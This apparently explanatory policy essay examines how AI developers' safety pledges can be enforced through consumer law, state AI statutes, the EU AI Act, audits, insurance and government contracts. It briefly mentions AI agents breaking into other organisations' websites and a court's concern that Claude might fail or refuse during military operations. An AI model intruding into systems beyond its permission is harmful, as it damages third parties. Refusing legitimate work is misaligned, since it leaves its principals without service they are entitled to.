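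| European Commission | Documents, access to models, changes and fines | A breach of EU law | Nothing directly, though Washington can put pressure on it |
| Auditor | Its fee, and publication if the contract allows it | Access to the company's records and staff | Little, unless a new law bars access |
| Insurers and customers | Damages, higher prices or an end to the contract | A breach of the policy or contract | Little, unless a new law shields developers from liability |
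| Public testing institute | Nothing | Models that the company chooses to share | Change its mission or close it |

### When a safety claim is false

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection agency, can act against a company for a deceptive statement even if no law required the company to make it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency has applied this standard to companies' privacy policies since the 1990s.

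A developer that falsely claims to test every model for biological dangers runs the same risk. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company can honestly change its mind. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or went on claiming to keep it after it had stopped. The agency would also have to show that customers cared about the promise, and many people who use a chatbot have never heard of the White House commitments.

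The FTC's first deception case against a company normally ends in an order without a fine. These orders usually last 20 years, and breaking one can be expensive. Facebook agreed to an FTC order on privacy in 2012, when Barack Obama was president. In 2019, under Donald Trump, it paid $5 billion for breaking that order.

The FTC can also release a company from an order. In December 2024 it barred Rytr, a small AI company, from selling a tool that wrote customer reviews. A year later, under new leaders, it set the order aside, citing Trump's AI policy. WilmerHale's *Year in Review* (2026) describes the FTC as now focusing on a much narrower range of issues, mainly the privacy and safety of children and teenagers.

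State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and do not answer to the president. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, based on $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications. An attorney general could try to count each visit to a misleading safety page as a separate violation.

Voters elect most state attorneys general in separate races. In November 2026 Democrats won five of these offices from Republicans, in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. According to Crowell & Moring's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026), the winners' promises on AI mostly concerned price-setting software and scams. They may not prioritise a company's broken promise on model testing, although Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*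 (2026) reports that a few states have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites.

Shareholders can also sue over false statements, whoever is president. This matters more now that Anthropic is public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But courts dismiss claims based on very general statements. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out a suit against the insurer Cigna because investors could not reasonably have relied on its statements about integrity. A suit over a company's claim to "take safety seriously" would probably fail for the same reason, while a suit over a false claim that an auditor had checked the company's controls in June might succeed.

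### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, whether or not any customer relied on their promises. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The law also bans materially false statements about those risks, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

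New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares both with the EU's rules, using an imaginary company with worldwide revenue of 40 billion dollars or euros.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Largest penalty | Largest penalty for the imaginary company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
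| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | €1.2 billion |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds audits from 2028. It also uses a computing threshold, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026).

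The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Suppose its framework promises two months of outside testing before each release, and skipping the tests would bring in another $200 million. Even if the company were sure that California would catch it, the maximum penalty for one violation would not deter it. Bad publicity might, as might a consumer-law case in which the state counted many violations.

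A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore holds a company only to its latest promise, though it gives outsiders a chance to object to changes.

The wording of a framework can also be disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, which had spotted Anthropic's deleted web text, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The Midas Project could not take the question to court because only the attorney general can enforce the law.

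A state attorney general needs evidence from inside the company. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and protects employees who reveal serious risks. New York requires these reports within 72 hours. In September, the New York attorney general's office urged people who work in the industry to report dangerous and possibly illegal activity. In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, including the RAISE Act, and is now hiring lawyers for it.

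### The European Commission

The European Commission can demand more than any American state. The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model itself, require changes to it, restrict or recall it, and order its developer to hand over documents. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

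In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed a voluntary EU code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they follow the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does, whereas a company that left the White House accord would face no such duty.

An American election does not change who runs the European Commission, though a president can threaten tariffs if the Commission fines American companies. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024. If the developer sells a model there, it has to assess the same model that Americans use, so Americans benefit somewhat from a law their own government cannot repeal.

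### The federal effort to displace state laws

A new president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override it, which lawyers call preemption. Technology companies argue that different rules in every state are expensive, particularly for small businesses. Their trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

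Congress has shown little enthusiasm for blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate, under Republican control, voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried other ways to limit them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied states with "onerous" ones part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a single national standard, as WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules already displace some state AI laws.

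None of these steps cancels a state law, but the pressure may have had some effect. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law much like SB 53, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one. xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the 2024 law at the time, and no court had ruled yet.

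In June a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The two members behind it, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it cover much the same areas.

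Then Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the override into a minimum standard, which would displace only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to this, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). WilmerHale now considers a broad federal override unlikely. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee that handles most AI bills, has opposed one. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to forbid it.

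A minimum standard could also cause disputes. Suppose federal law required a report within 72 hours of any incident that injured someone, while a state allowed 15 days but also covered near misses. Neither law clearly protects people more, so a court might have to decide which does.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws have one more chance before January, because the outgoing Congress could attach an override to a must-pass bill. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) warns of this but notes that a similar attempt failed in 2025. The new Congress could refuse to pay for federal lawsuits against state AI laws, but it will find it harder to replace those laws with a strong federal one, since Trump can veto it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December,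 Fiefia, the head of CCIA and a privacy advocate all doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. State laws will therefore probably remain the main American rules on AI until at least 2029, when a president and Congress of the same party could displace them.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business so that investors could own ordinary shares in it. To do this without much legal risk, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to object. In October 2025, after OpenAI accepted conditions, both agreed not to object.

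The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards, and can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI also has to tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is run.

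These promises are much firmer than those in the accord, but most of them concern who makes decisions. An attorney general could prove fairly easily that OpenAI had abolished the committee. But if the committee met, heard the evidence and approved a dangerous model, OpenAI would have kept its promise.

A presidential election does not replace either state's attorney general, but voters in both states elect theirs. If a new attorney general is not interested in enforcement, usually no one else can take over, because courts seldom let members of the public enforce a charity's duties. The attorneys general also have less leverage now. Before October 2025, they could hold up a deal that OpenAI badly wanted. Now they would have to ask a court to interfere with a company that has already sold shares to investors, which they might hesitate to do over a late notice or a skipped meeting. Anthropic,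 Google and Meta never needed this kind of approval, so they made no such promises.

### Who pays the auditor?

A company can hire an outside auditor to enforce its pledge. Under the accord, six developers are due to have outside auditors by the end of December 2026, but an auditor's contract limits how independent it can be. Fiefia told the December panel that Utah's legislators were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company selects and pays its own auditor. CCIA's Matt Schruers replied that lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure.

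Economists have tested whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. In the western Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors found only 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particles in smoke. The true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

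| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Nothing that the accord requires |
| Accounts of a listed American company | The company | A committee of independent directors | The auditor's opinion, and notice of a dismissal within four business days |
| Gujarat experiment | A central fund | Not the factory | Nothing directly, since reports went to the regulator |

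Accounting may be the easiest of these models for an AI developer to copy. A company pays its own auditor but cannot quietly dismiss an inconvenient one, and the outgoing auditor must state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account of the dismissal. A developer could put both rules into a contract without waiting for a law.

A contract binds only the people who sign it. If a developer cancels its audits, the auditor can sue for its fee, but it may prefer to settle and keep a good relationship with the industry. The developer could reduce this problem by also giving someone else, such as a university or a large customer, the right to enforce the contract. The contract should also expressly allow the auditor to publish its findings, because an ordinary confidentiality clause would let the developer sue an auditor that revealed a serious failure.

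### Insurers, customers and deposits

An insurer can charge a company more for being careless. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year for insurance against harm its models cause, and the insurer takes $4 million off if an auditor approves the developer's controls. Dropping the audit would cost the developer $4 million a year, whoever is in government. If the developer lied to get the discount, the insurer could refuse to pay a claim. But insurers care only about harm they might have to pay for. If a new government shielded developers from lawsuits, they would need less insurance, and the discount would shrink with the premium.

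Customers can also write safety terms into their contracts. A hospital might require an AI company to report any incident that exposes patients' records, and end the contract if the company fails to do so. It would have less reason to insist on tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, since its own patients would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

A developer could also put money at risk. For example, it could deposit $100 million with a trustee, who must give the money to a named charity if the auditor has not published its conclusions by 30 September. The trustee would only have to check whether the conclusions had been published, and no government official would have to act.

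Companies already do something similar with debt. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds on which it would pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest, or €2.5 million a year on each €1 billion, if it missed its emissions targets. Enel missed its 2023 target and blamed the energy crisis, during which the Italian government had wanted coal plants to keep running, but it still had to pay the bondholders. Such automatic enforcement is an advantage, but an AI developer that feared a hostile government might want an exception for audits that the law forbids.

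### Testing institutes in London and Washington

Britain and the United States both have public institutes that test AI models. Their staff see more than almost any other outsiders, but they depend on companies for access.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the British AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept the institute after taking office in July 2024. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving out bias and free speech. The institute still tests models and publishes research. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it has not passed a law giving the institute the right to inspect them.

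The American institute has changed more. The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's consortium of companies and researchers also dropped "safety" from its name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By November 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

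Testing continued under the new names. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do. In November the institute asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

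Both institutes probably survived because the new governments also wanted to know what the models could do, but neither government had to keep its institute's old purpose. CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directions from Trump's commerce secretary. A developer that promised Biden's officials in 2024 to submit its models for testing could keep that promise in 2026 even if the testers were looking for different dangers. The new Congress may ask about this, and WilmerHale expects questions about the effect of recent changes in the institute's leadership and staff.

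### Anthropic and the Department of War

A government can be a customer as well as an enforcer, and it is hard to hold a government to a contract. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other developers each signed contracts worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe the dispute that followed over how the department could use Anthropic's model, Claude.

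Anthropic's terms barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

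A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally switch to another, and by May the department had agreed to use products from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. But in March Hegseth had also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let the department stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Officials ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's own systems within 180 days.

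Anthropic sued over both designations, with conflicting results. In August a federal judge in California struck one down, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law did not require the government to show bad intent, and that it was enough that Claude might fail or refuse during an operation (Steptoe 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*). The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

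The majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates, which is true of nearly every software company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government over unpaid bills would count as a risk too.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation remained in force at the beginning of December.

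Anthropic kept its promise in the sense that it kept its limits. But the contract was worth at most $200 million, and the company claims that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has confirmed that figure, and Harris and Cho also report a surge in the number of people using Claude. Other developers will still have noticed the cost. The dispute arose without a change of government, since the same administration signed the contract in 2025 and demanded new terms in 2026. A successor government could use the same powers against a company whose limits its predecessor had accepted.

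### Do enforceable pledges lead firms to promise less?

A company has a reason to promise less when it knows someone can enforce its promises. Suppose a developer would promise ten safety tests but run only four if nobody could enforce the promise. If a regulator could punish it for running fewer tests than it promised, it might promise six and run all six, which would be better than four. But it might instead promise and run only three, and the public would then get one test fewer than it would without enforcement.

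Some evidence suggests that companies retreat in this way. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies that had set climate targets and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise them. They may have feared being accused of exaggeration, though companies have other reasons to keep quiet. Many privacy policies have become long and vague since the FTC began to enforce them, which makes them hard to violate.

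Lawyers' advice after the midterms could make companies' safety commitments more accurate or discourage companies from making them. WilmerHale's warning about voluntary commitments may discourage them, but an article in the National Law Review advises companies to ensure that their public safety statements are accurate and match their internal records. A developer that follows this advice might correct a false claim or start doing what it had claimed to do. The article also recommends keeping a list of safety incidents, which would give an attorney general or a congressional committee better evidence. Jones Walker suggests that Congress could investigate companies that make public safety commitments, which may make silence look safer. Manny Rutinel, a newly elected Democrat from Colorado, wants to hold companies accountable for misrepresenting their safety practices, according to MeriTalk.

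SB 53 does not appear to have prompted Anthropic to drop its unconditional promise to pause, although the decision came eight weeks after the law took effect. Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It also had no need to hurry, because SB 53 let it change its framework at any time.

The 2023 signatories scored 52 percent on average. If enforcement raised that to 90 percent, companies would have to cut their promises by more than 42 percent before enforcement left the public with less than it gets now. This estimate is rough, because the study counted what companies had published and the 90 percent is a guess.

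A law can also keep companies from escaping enforcement by promising nothing. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, though they can fill it with modest promises. Illinois will add audits in 2028. The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, even if they have never promised to.
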